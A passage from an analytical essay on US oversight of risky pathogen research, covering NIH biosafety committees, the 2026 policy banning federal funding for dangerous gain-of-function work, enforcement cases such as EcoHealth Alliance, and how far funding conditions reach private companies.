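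Public reports let neighbours, journalists and other laboratories learn from accidents, but staff may hesitate to report a mistake that will appear on their employer's website. Some of the campus safety managers had suggested anonymous reporting. NIH proposes a separate national centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses and remove identifying details. NIH would not use these reports to punish an institution unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. The centre could make staff more willing to report near misses, but a worker who needs treatment for an exposure would still face a public report.

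One IBC member, or a small group, could approve lower-risk research without a full meeting, which the current rules forbid. For example, a single reviewer could approve a project on natural dengue virus, but the virologist's glowing version would still go to the whole committee. The full IBC could lower containment for group 2 agents without asking NIH. NIH would still make the first decision on lowering containment for any agent in groups 3 and 4, and would set containment for new agents that have no established classification.

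The current Guidelines require NIH's approval for two kinds of experiment, transferring drug resistance and cloning genes for very potent toxins. Neither is on the draft's list of work that needs NIH's approval. The separate 2026 policy on high-risk life-science research has its own rules for work that makes pathogens more dangerous. The draft would bring far more research under review, but it would also shift some decisions from NIH to local committees.

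The new rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants or plant pathogens that do not cause human disease, according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026). The current Guidelines recommend the highest level of plant containment for experiments with a few exotic threats to major crops, such as soybean rust. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that some of the microbiologists it consulted thought non-biomedical plant research was outside an IBC's proper role. Others wanted to keep the review because the Department of Agriculture does not require a permit for all such work.

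NIH accepted comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and planned for the final policy to take effect six months after publication. It asked for ideas on how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, had already called for a policy that applies to everyone and for Congress to write it into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). NIH cannot do either by changing its grant terms.

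### The case for and against local committees

Both the Guidelines and the draft rely on institutions to review their own research. Supporters of local review argue that a local committee knows things that an official in Maryland does not, such as how well a laboratory trains its students or whether its ventilation keeps failing. Even when an institution hires an outside body to run its IBC, NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* require the committee to document that it knows the local training, laboratory conditions and procedures. The committee must also include two unaffiliated members who can represent the surrounding community, and someone on site must have the power to carry out its decisions.

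Local review can also be faster, because a committee that meets every month can approve a small change without sending it to a national office that handles requests from the whole country. Some microbiologists wanted to go further and replace NIH approval for certain experiments with more power for biosafety officers.

Critics can object that the institution gains money and prestige from the work it judges. Most members of its institutional biosafety committee may be colleagues of the scientist whose project they review, and may need that scientist's goodwill when their own projects come up for review. The conflict-of-interest rule covers a member's own research and finances, but it does not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with colleagues.

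The two outside members are only a partial safeguard, because the Guidelines do not set a quorum and NIH only recommends that at least one of them attend each meeting. A five-member committee with a simple-majority quorum could therefore approve an experiment with only its three employees present. The draft keeps the two outside seats but does not require either member to attend. Requiring at least one outside member to be present for a vote to count would be a simple improvement.

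Public minutes let outsiders check a committee's reasoning, though usually after it has made the decision. An externally run IBC makes the reviewers more independent of the scientist. But a company that runs one for a fee may worry about losing a client if it refuses too many projects.

The quality of committee review also varies. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", so two competent committees can set different precautions for the same experiment. A large research university can draw on specialists in virology, animal care and engineering, while a small college may have one safety manager with several other jobs. Biosafety Now asked NIH to ensure that IBCs have resources similar to those of other institutional review bodies, and some campus safety managers proposed giving biosafety programmes a percentage of grant money. The draft would standardize minutes and incident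 reports and require training, but it does not set aside money for the committees.

Local knowledge and speed are good reasons to leave routine work to an IBC, since most mistakes in that work would endanger only a few people in the laboratory. They are weaker reasons when an accident could start an outbreak, because much of the harm would fall on people far from the campus who have no seat on the committee.

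## Funding conditions on dual-use and gain-of-function research

Since 2012 the federal government has added conditions on funding for research that could start an epidemic or help someone make a biological weapon. Under these conditions, reviewers from outside the institution assess the riskiest work, which the NIH Guidelines mostly leave to local committees. The latest version, released by the White House in July 2026, bars federal funding for some experiments.

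### Accidents, misuse and gain-of-function research

Biosafety measures, such as air filters, reduce the chance that a pathogen will infect a laboratory worker or escape by accident. Biosecurity measures, such as freezer locks, guard against the theft and deliberate misuse of both pathogens and information.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The danger may lie in a published method that others could follow. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, trace DURC policy to a 2004 National Research Council report, which recommended reviewing "experiments of concern" before they went ahead.

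Gain-of-function research is defined by what the experiment does to the organism. In laboratories, the term covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, so the glowing dengue virus described earlier would count. In policy debates, it usually means making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) and gain-of-function research overlap. In 2011 two research teams with NIH funding reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The altered virus might have escaped by accident, and the published papers might have helped someone recreate it. But a study of how to hide a toxin from standard tests could be DURC without making any microbe more dangerous.

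Supporters of gain-of-function work on pathogens argue that it shows how viruses evolve and helps with vaccine design. Critics reply that no laboratory is reliable enough to hold a virus that could cause a pandemic. Much of the disagreement is over whether safer methods would produce the same knowledge. Gillum and colleagues report that some critics recommend safer substitutes for the real virus, while virologists object that a substitute may not infect cells or survive in the environment as the real virus does.

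### The rules from 2012 to 2026

The federal government has drawn the line in seven different ways since the bird flu controversy.

| Measure | Trigger | Who reviews | Work without federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 DURC policy | Work with any of 15 listed agents and toxins that could have one of seven listed effects and meets the DURC definition | The funding agency | Not covered |
| 2014 institutional policy | The same agents, effects and definition | The investigator and a committee at the institution, with the funding agency | Covered at institutions that received federal life-science money, voluntary elsewhere |
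| 2014–2017 funding pause | New funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | Agency heads could grant exceptions | Government asked researchers to pause voluntarily |
| 2017 framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | A panel in the health department, after referral by the funding agency | Not covered |
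| 2024 combined policy | DURC with a longer list of agents, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The investigator and institution, then the funding agency, with a higher-level review for the second group | Not bound |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and could seriously affect society | Funding agencies, under White House guidance | White House to write a strategy for it |
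| 2026 High-Risk Policy | Work with any biological agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | The investigator and institution, then one national review body, then the funding agency | Funded institutions must identify and report it, others are encouraged to oversee it |

The 2014 policy extended to privately funded work with the listed agents at institutions that took federal life-science money, though Gillum and colleagues describe all the policies up to 2024 as applying only to federally funded research. Individual agencies did not necessarily write their grant terms that broadly. The National Science Foundation's *Dual Use Research of Concern* applied the policy to research for which the agency's own grants might be used.

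The 2024 policy merged the earlier ones and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. At a workshop in October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers told Gillum and colleagues that its key terms were unclear and that it created unfunded administrative work. One participant expected two institutions to read the same rules quite differently.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the 2024 policy was due to start. The order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 7, 2025, NIH dropped its rules for applying the 2024 policy and announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would refuse new applications for dangerous gain-of-function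 research. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but is dated July 20, 2026.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), or 2026 High-Risk Policy, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A project must meet both parts of a test to fall under the ban. First, it must involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

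1. making the agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
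7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Research that helps a harmless soil bacterium grow on a new plant would meet the first part of the test through outcome five, but probably not the second.

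Potential DGOF research is work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and seriously harm society, but may turn out not to be DGOF. It can still receive federal money after an outside review. The policy treats an outcome as potential if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not put a number on a non-trivial likelihood or a substantial risk, although the first leads to review and the second to a ban.

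The earlier DURC policies relied on lists of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a move from these lists to a test based on the consequences of the research. A list is easy to check, but it cannot include an organism that nobody has made yet. The new ban, for instance, covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. But under the wider test, a scientist working with an ordinary pathogen can no longer establish that the policy doesn't apply by looking up the pathogen's name.

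The policy is also unclear about medical research. It does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and a footnote calls for weighing the benefits of research that contributes to them. But the main text bans funding for anything that meets the DGOF definition and does not explain when a medical benefit would take a project outside that definition.

A separate part of the policy bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern elsewhere abroad. Risky research in other countries with inadequate oversight needs a case-by-case assessment before it can receive funding.

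### One proposal under the new rules

Suppose the dengue virologist now plans to apply for an NIH grant to study which mutations let the virus escape the antibodies a vaccine induces. Her experiment could produce a virus that the vaccine no longer stops, which is the second outcome on the list.

Every applicant for federal life-science money must attest in writing whether the proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research. The virologist decides that hers may be potential DGOF. Before applying, she must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with her university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the institutional biosafety committee but, unlike the NIH Guidelines, reserves no seats for outsiders. A university official,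 the institutional contact for DGOF, certifies that the application is truthful.

If NIH is considering the proposal for funding, the virologist and the committee must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become DGOF research. The virologist might replace the live virus with particles that carry its surface proteins but cannot reproduce. Extra containment alone would not be enough, because the policy does not let the plan serve as a way to conduct DGOF research safely.

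The assessment then goes to a single independent review body that serves all federal agencies. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It aims to make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the material. An agency head can request a review within 30 days for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, provided the work's potential benefits exceed its risks.

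NIH then decides whether to fund the project. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, has argued that funders will no longer assess their own work. The new body does take over the risk review from the agency that wants to fund the science, but the funding agencies jointly set it up, and under the policy it can only make recommendations.

If the virologist gets the grant, the university's committee must check at least once a year that she is following the plan. If an unexpected result suggests that the work has become DGOF research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

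### Audits and penalties

Most applicants will attest that their work is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum.

The audit rate affects whether a laboratory saves money by being honest. Suppose a laboratory receives $2 million a year in federal life-science money, so a five-year ban would cost it $10 million. It could spend $300,000 redesigning its project to make it acceptable, or it could file a false attestation. If auditors examine 25% of negative attestations and recognize half of the false ones they see, the chance of detection is 12.5% and the expected loss from lying is $1.25 million, much more than the cost of redesigning. If they examine only 2%, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and lying becomes cheaper. On these assumed figures, honesty is cheaper only if the audit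 rate exceeds 6%. Whistleblowers and journal editors would add to the chance of detection.

The maximum penalty for a violator is immediate loss of current federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funding. Agencies may treat a scientist's violation as the university's, which puts other laboratories' grants at risk. New awards must also include an agreement that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act.

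These penalties can apply to a deliberately false attestation, but also to a failure to recognize and report that a project has unexpectedly become DGOF research. A scientist therefore has reason to worry about making an honest mistake over a vague definition. She could report every borderline project and accept a delay of several months, or avoid the subject.

### Other work at a funded institution

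Suppose a foundation pays the same university for an experiment to make a bird virus spread more easily between mammals. If the experiment met the DGOF definition, the 2026 policy would bar federal money from it but would not stop the university from doing it with the foundation's money.

The policy does require institutions that receive federal life-science money to evaluate all their life-science research against the definitions. Each year, they must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF research to their main federal life-science funder. That agency can keep the report confidential as business information, but must include information about such work in its own annual report to the White House. A university that failed to report the bird virus experiment could lose its federal grants.

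The 2026 policy applies across the whole institution, but more weakly than the NIH Guidelines do. Where the Guidelines apply, the biosafety committee must approve such a project before it begins. The 2026 policy adds a yearly report, which might arrive after the experiment is over. It does not require the independent review body to review the project, and the random audits would not catch it because they cover attestations in federal funding applications.

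The wording leaves some room for agencies to ask for more. One passage only "strongly" encourages funded institutions to develop plans to prevent and stop DGOF research, while another requires them to have policies for "identifying and addressing" it in all their life-science work. The policy is also inconsistent about which institutions need a review entity. One passage limits the requirement to institutions that propose or support federally funded work with DGOF potential, but another applies it to every institution that receives any federal life-science money. Under the second reading, a small college with one grant to study plant growth would have to set up a five-member committee.

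The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, but it warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a statute.

### Why the policy mostly leaves out computational research

The policy exempts "purely computational" research from the ban, including software and models that design biological agents, unless a country, institution or individual of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory and that work would be DGOF or potential DGOF research.

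The U.S. Government does not give a reason for the exemption, but the exemption fits the policy's definition of DGOF research. The definition requires work with a biological agent, meaning a microbe, toxin or other infectious or harmful biological material. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody builds it. The exemption also keeps ordinary computational biology, such as predicting how a virus will evolve, out of a review process designed for laboratory experiments.

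The administration has another reason to encourage this work. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* pointed to the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI whose priorities include biotechnology.

The physical boundary deals well with accidents but less well with misuse. A design file can be copied and sent abroad in seconds, and someone with no federal grant could try to build what it describes. The policy lists information hazards among the possible harms to society. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other technology executives and scientists in asking Congress to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, as Nextgov reported. Screening would catch some dangerous designs when someone tries to turn them into physical material.

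For now, the White House plans to convene a group of federal agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology. The policy gives the group no power to review or stop a project.

### The suspended projects and the dispute over the policy

NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. About half involved tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some of the others studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. NIH later paused at least a few more projects.

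Scientists questioned the choice of tuberculosis because the disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so a sudden epidemic is unlikely. This is a good argument against suspending tuberculosis research in general, but a weaker one against suspending an experiment that might make the bacterium resistant to antibiotics. Suspending the antibody projects is harder to defend under the text of the 2026 policy, which covers only research with a biological agent.

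Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long advocated tighter controls on risky pathogen research, but he judged that the new policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to an extract republished as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy's vague wording could lead to both errors. A lenient university might decide that a dangerous experiment carried no substantial risk, while a cautious one might treat routine work on drug resistance as potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

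Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, was more critical and thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease. She also pointed out that researchers often cannot predict an experiment's results, which is why they do the experiment. This is a serious problem for a rule that requires them to declare likely outcomes in advance and may punish them for missing one. Her claim about the administration's intentions is harder to establish from the policy, but unclear terms and a possible five-year ban could together discourage research even if that was not the intention.

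The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to bring foreign laboratories up to US standards. For domestic research, he told CIDRAP, he preferred investment in safer facilities and better training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

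Bhattacharya made the government's case in *The Wall Street Journal* on the day of the release, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all, that the whole biomedical field must assess and monitor its risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for reporting them. Better facilities only partly address the first point, because even a very good laboratory can have an accident and its published results can be misused. The health department maintains, in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research or its publication.

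A ban makes sense for an experiment that could cause a pandemic and offers little that safer work could not. If the descriptions in *Science* are representative, the 40 suspensions cast doubt on the government's ability to identify such experiments. Clearer examples of permitted and prohibited experiments would help researchers more than another general definition.

### The guidance due in November 2026

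Federal agencies were supposed to provide that detail within 120 days, by November 17 if counted from the date on the policy, July 20, or by November 25 if counted from its public release. No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December 2026. However, the policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, which is January 16, 2027, if counted from July 20.

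The delay matters most for the suspended projects. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged work would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The government will lift the wider suspension only when agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms are in place. A tuberculosis laboratory that lost access to its grant in 2025 therefore cannot yet use the process meant to decide whether its work is acceptable.

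Universities must set up their review entities and appoint their DGOF contacts within 180 days of the policy's issue. Agencies that use the longer period for their guidance could therefore publish it on the same day that universities must finish.

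## Whether the conditions changed what laboratories did

The argument's third premise is that the biosafety conditions changed conduct. That could mean that institutions set up the required committees, that researchers followed the rules, or that accidents and misuse became rarer. There is good evidence that the committees exist and some evidence about researchers' behaviour, but there are no reliable figures on whether accidents or misuse declined.

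### Committees on paper and in practice

NIH can easily check whether an institution has a biosafety committee, because the committee must be on NIH's register. In 2025 NIH began posting the rosters of all active committees online, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. NIH officials told GAO that NIH would not fund a pathogen proposal if the institution's committee had declined to approve it.

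A registered committee may still do very little. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred institutions for their committees' minutes. It reported that many committees rarely met or could not produce proper minutes. The group had an interest in finding failures, but its request was a fair test because the NIH Guidelines already entitled the public to see the minutes.

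More recent complaints come from the people who run biosafety programmes. ABSA International (2026), their professional association, surveyed the field in 2025 and 2026 and sent the results to NIH. It asked for biosafety committees to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that protect laboratory animals and human volunteers. One respondent wrote that universities offer minimal support and do a lot of "checking the box" when they do not make compliance a priority. The association published the comments and the number of likes each received but not the number of participants, so it is unclear how common these experiences are among safety staff.

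### Three breaches and their penalties

Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH Guidelines within a year of their release. In early 1977, while racing other laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene, they used a plasmid called pBR322, which NIH's advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. By their own account, they destroyed the bacteria when they realized this and repeated the experiment with an older, certified plasmid. *Science* made the breach public that September, and a Senate subcommittee questioned the scientists in November. NIH did not take away their grants. It had certified pBR322 in July, so the breach probably endangered nobody.

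Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, faced heavier penalties. In July 1980 he treated two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, by adding genes to their bone marrow cells. His university's committee on human research had not approved the experiment, and the material included recombinant DNA. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported the story that October, NIH investigated and found that he had broken its rules on both human research and recombinant DNA. Cline lost several federal grants, resigned as head of his division and faced extra checks on later applications. NIH could penalize him for treating patients abroad because his research at home still depended on its funding.

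EcoHealth Alliance, the nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, received the heaviest penalty. NIH was funding it to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. When EcoHealth's second-year progress report described hybrids of SARS-like viruses, NIH staff saw a risk and added a condition to the next year's award, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The condition required EcoHealth to stop work on any hybrid whose growth increased by more than a set amount.

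EcoHealth filed its fifth-year report in August 2021, almost two years late. The report described mice that became sicker when infected with a hybrid virus than with the original one, and NIH said EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth said it had disclosed the data earlier and that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file. The health department (HHS) later added a forensic review of the system's logs to its case file, and lists the review in its *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025).

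HHS suspended EcoHealth from new federal awards on May 15, 2024 (*Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, HHS, 2024). EcoHealth contested the case and proposed a settlement in September. In January 2025, HHS debarred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. Wolf (2025), in *HHS cuts off funding for EcoHealth Alliance*, attributed the debarment to an alleged failure to report dangerous gain-of-function experiments. EcoHealth's ban runs from the suspension to May 14, 2029, and covers grants and contracts across the executive branch unless an agency head makes a written exception (HHS, 2025).

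These are the best-known cases, not a complete list. Journalists brought the two California breaches to public attention. In the EcoHealth case, NIH staff spotted the hybrid viruses by reading a progress report, which is how grant oversight should work. Yet HHS took two years and nine months after the late report to suspend the organisation. By then a congressional committee had been investigating, and the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) credits that committee's evidence for the outcome.

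### Everyday compliance

Most biosafety rules concern routine matters such as training, waste and protective equipment, and NIH seldom checks compliance with them directly. GAO found that NIH's grant terms refer to outside biosafety standards, but NIH neither monitors whether grantees meet them nor requires documented assurance that they do. For the most dangerous pathogens, NIH relies on inspections by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

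In a comment in the biosafety association's survey, a safety officer wrote that researchers show little respect for the precautions for the lowest-risk work "unless we point to NIH Guidelines". They are less impressed by the biosafety manual that NIH and the CDC publish, because they know it is only advice. The officer therefore gets more cooperation from the same laboratories by citing the document that carries a financial penalty. This is direct evidence that the condition matters even when NIH punishes nobody. It is only one anonymous account, but ten people endorsed it, and only one comment in the published results received more likes.

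Other practitioners expect researchers to find ways around the rules. At the workshop that Gillum and colleagues held on the 2024 policy, one participant predicted that lead scientists would "become wordsmiths" and describe their experiments to avoid review. Another asked whether anyone measured if such rules worked. Some called the policy performative, meaning it would reassure the public without making research safer. The policy never took effect, so these are informed predictions, and they come from participants invited through professional networks. But Gillum and colleagues also describe a widespread culture of "getting round" biosafety policy, and cite earlier research in which high-status scientists often resisted safety requirements.

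### The four projects that reached federal review

The clearest record of changed research comes from the 2017 framework for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The health department's review group assessed only four projects before the framework ended, according to *Research Reviews*, the official tally from the department's preparedness office (ASPR).

| Research | Referred | Result |
|---|---|---|
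| How H7N9 bird flu could evolve to spread through the air | 2018 | Funded with added conditions |
| How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | 2018 | Funded with added conditions |
| Part of a programme of influenza research centres | 2019 | Only the work without enhanced pathogens received money |
| Not disclosed | 2024 | Not funded |

NIH first funded the two bird flu projects in 2013. When the government paused funding for such experiments in October 2014, NIH redirected the money within those grants to other research, and it did not release money for the original work until 2019. Federal funders therefore kept two laboratories from spending their grants on these experiments for more than four years. GAO examined the paperwork for both awards and found that NIH then added the terms the reviewers recommended, such as extra reporting.

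The official accounts of the 2019 project differ. GAO reported in 2023 that the reviewers had found it acceptable with more safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the scientists switched to other methods. ASPR now describes the enhanced-pathogen part as unacceptable in the form proposed. By both accounts, the scientists did not use NIH money for that part of the work.

Four projects is a small number compared with how much work NIH supported on the agents and toxins listed in the dual-use policies, which it told GAO was roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year. Most of these would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so the small number of referrals does not prove that NIH failed to refer projects. But nobody outside the agencies could rule that out, because the framework applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen and did not define the phrase.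 One expert told GAO that it could mean either more likely than not or certain. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but the NIH institute that made all the referrals had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

Because of such definitions, the EcoHealth project that later led to the five-year debarment never went to the departmental reviewers. NIH decided that the grant fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people, and because it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans.

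In January 2023, GAO recommended a clearer standard and more openness about who the reviewers were and how they applied their criteria. HHS had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025. Officials had a serious reason to keep the reviewers' names confidential, because some staff had received threats over their perceived role in gain-of-function research. But they could still have published the reviewers' qualifications, as GAO suggested.

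### Accidents, misuse and the missing comparison

Biologists in the 1970s feared that a recombinant organism would escape from a laboratory and cause an epidemic. None is known to have done so, though whether the COVID-19 virus was such an organism remains in dispute. The NIH Guidelines may have helped prevent this, but the danger may also have been smaller than people feared. NIH began to relax its containment rules substantially in 1979, and no wave of infections followed, which suggests that at least some of the early precautions were unnecessary.

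GAO reviewed 11 publications on gain-of-function research, seven of them commentaries, along with several policy reports, and interviewed eight experts. Seven experts identified no illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from such research. The eighth said it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". If that expert is right, one failure did far more harm than all the smaller accidents the rules could have prevented.

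Even a record with no accidents would tell us little about how safe the work was, because there are so few projects. NIH identified 21 that were subject to the 2014 pause. If each had a 13% chance of an accident, which would be far too dangerous to allow, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 21 would finish without one.

Ordinary laboratory infections are more common, but the data on them are poor. Respondents to the biosafety association's surveys complained that many of the figures date from when scientists still pipetted by mouth, and that institutions' safety records are scattered and unpublished. Better reporting can also make a successful rule look like a failure. Suppose a university has 40 accidents a year and its staff report a quarter of them, or ten. A new rule cuts accidents to 25 and raises the share reported to 80%. Reports double to 20, although accidents have fallen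 by more than a third.

Misuse is harder still to measure. An attack that never happened leaves no record, and somebody could misuse a published method decades later.

The effect of the conditions is hard to measure because nobody has observed the same laboratories without them. Scientists have their own reasons to avoid infecting themselves and their colleagues, and they followed the 1974 moratorium even though breaking it carried no financial penalty. Companies outside the NIH system are a poor comparison group because they do different work and may publish less about their accidents. If NIH adopts its 2026 draft policy, it could get better evidence by introducing the policy at randomly chosen institutions first, requiring the same accident reporting everywhere, and comparing the results.

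### Is a funder too lenient with its own grantees?

Critics argue that a funder is badly placed to police the scientists it supports. NIH wants the research to succeed, and punishing a grantee can mean admitting that it chose or supervised the project badly. The EcoHealth case supports this criticism. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) cites a January 2023 audit by the department's own inspector general. The audit's title faults both NIH and EcoHealth for not monitoring awards effectively. The 2017 framework also left the final decision with the funder, because the departmental reviewers could only make recommendations.

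Universities have a similar conflict of interest. One respondent to the ABSA International surveys, who had moved to a university from defence research, complained that the official who hands out grant money and recruits star scientists also oversees compliance. The respondent had seen almost no consequences for rule-breaking unless it obviously endangered human health.

Defenders can reply that a threat may work without being carried out. In the earlier model, even a chance below 1% of losing its grants gave Harvard reason to comply. Penalties would be rare in such a system because most institutions would comply. The San Francisco scientists fit this account, since they abandoned a successful experiment and started again even though NIH never took away a grant.

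However, penalties would also be rare if most violations went unnoticed. Unannounced inspections of randomly chosen laboratories could show which explanation is right. If inspectors visited 100 laboratories and found three serious breaches, the threat would probably be working. If they found 40, penalties would be rare because NIH was missing most violations. Without such inspections, the defenders' reply is convincing for rules that are easy to check, such as having a committee and registering experiments, but much weaker for what scientists do when working alone.

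An independent regulator would not necessarily do better. The CDC helps to regulate the most dangerous pathogens, but in June 2014 its own staff sent another laboratory anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed, and may have exposed many workers. Regular inspections do seem to help, though. One survey respondent who had worked in laboratories with and without CDC registration considered the registered ones safer because CDC inspectors visit them.

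The independent review body planned under the 2026 High-Risk Policy partly addresses the critics' concerns. To protect the body's independence, ASPR plans to run it through a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government under contract. But the funding agencies will still decide whether to punish violations.

On this evidence, the third premise holds for committees and for a handful of high-risk experiments that federal funders stopped or altered. It probably also holds for some routine precautions, because safety staff can cite a rule that funding depends on. The claim that funding conditions made accidents or misuse rarer is plausible but unproven.

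## Where the funding lever stops in biology

The argument's first premise is that the institutions doing risky biology needed public money. This was largely true in 1976, when most recombinant DNA research took place in universities and government laboratories. But Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who helped invent the technique, co-founded Genentech that year. A company without grants had no public funding to lose if it ignored the NIH Guidelines. Public authorities have since tried to oversee privately funded biology through voluntary registration, local ordinances, a federal statute on dangerous pathogens and, most recently, rules about where grant recipients may buy DNA.

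### The bills that would have covered companies

In July 1976, just after the Guidelines appeared, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to explore every way of making the whole research community follow them. Ford responded by creating the committee of federal agencies that recommended a new law the following year.

Supporters of a law disagreed about who should run the system. Kennedy wanted a new national commission, while Representative Paul Rogers, who led the effort in the House, preferred to give the job to the health department. The scientific case for a law was also weakening. In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. According to Talbot, they agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

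Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September. A simpler House bill in 1978 would have applied the NIH rules to everyone for two years, but it never reached the floor either. Congress therefore left companies out of the system when the danger looked smaller than in 1976, without concluding that grant conditions were enough to control a serious hazard.

### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

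In January 1980, NIH added a section to the Guidelines on voluntary compliance. Companies could register their experiments, ask NIH how the rules applied and have it check the membership of their biosafety committees. NIH promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees. Some also asked NIH to review plans to grow more than 10 litres of engineered bacteria, including to produce human insulin and growth hormone.

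Companies had several reasons to cooperate, including legal liability. If an engineered organism injured a worker or a neighbour, a court might treat the company's failure to follow a widely accepted safety standard as evidence of negligence.

Patents gave NIH more direct influence over companies. Stanford University managed the patents on the basic gene-splicing method, which Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed partly with NIH money. In 1978 NIH agreed to let Stanford license the invention if licensees followed the containment standards in the Guidelines. Dozens of companies took licences when Stanford began offering them in 1981. A company that had never applied for a grant could be bound by a private contract to follow those standards, because public money had helped pay for the original discovery.

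Local politics also gave companies a reason to follow the NIH rules. Berkeley and Emeryville in California both made the rules compulsory, and the early biotechnology company Cetus had laboratories in the area. A company that already followed the rules could more easily reassure a town council.

The 51 registrations show that many companies were willing to deal with NIH, but not how carefully they worked or how many others stayed away. A company could leave the scheme without losing any public money. By 1980 NIH had relaxed many of its containment rules, so compliance was less of a burden than it would have been in 1976 (a lower C in the earlier model), and fairly weak incentives could be enough to secure it. Companies would be less willing to comply voluntarily with a rule that stopped a profitable product.

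### How Cambridge bound everyone

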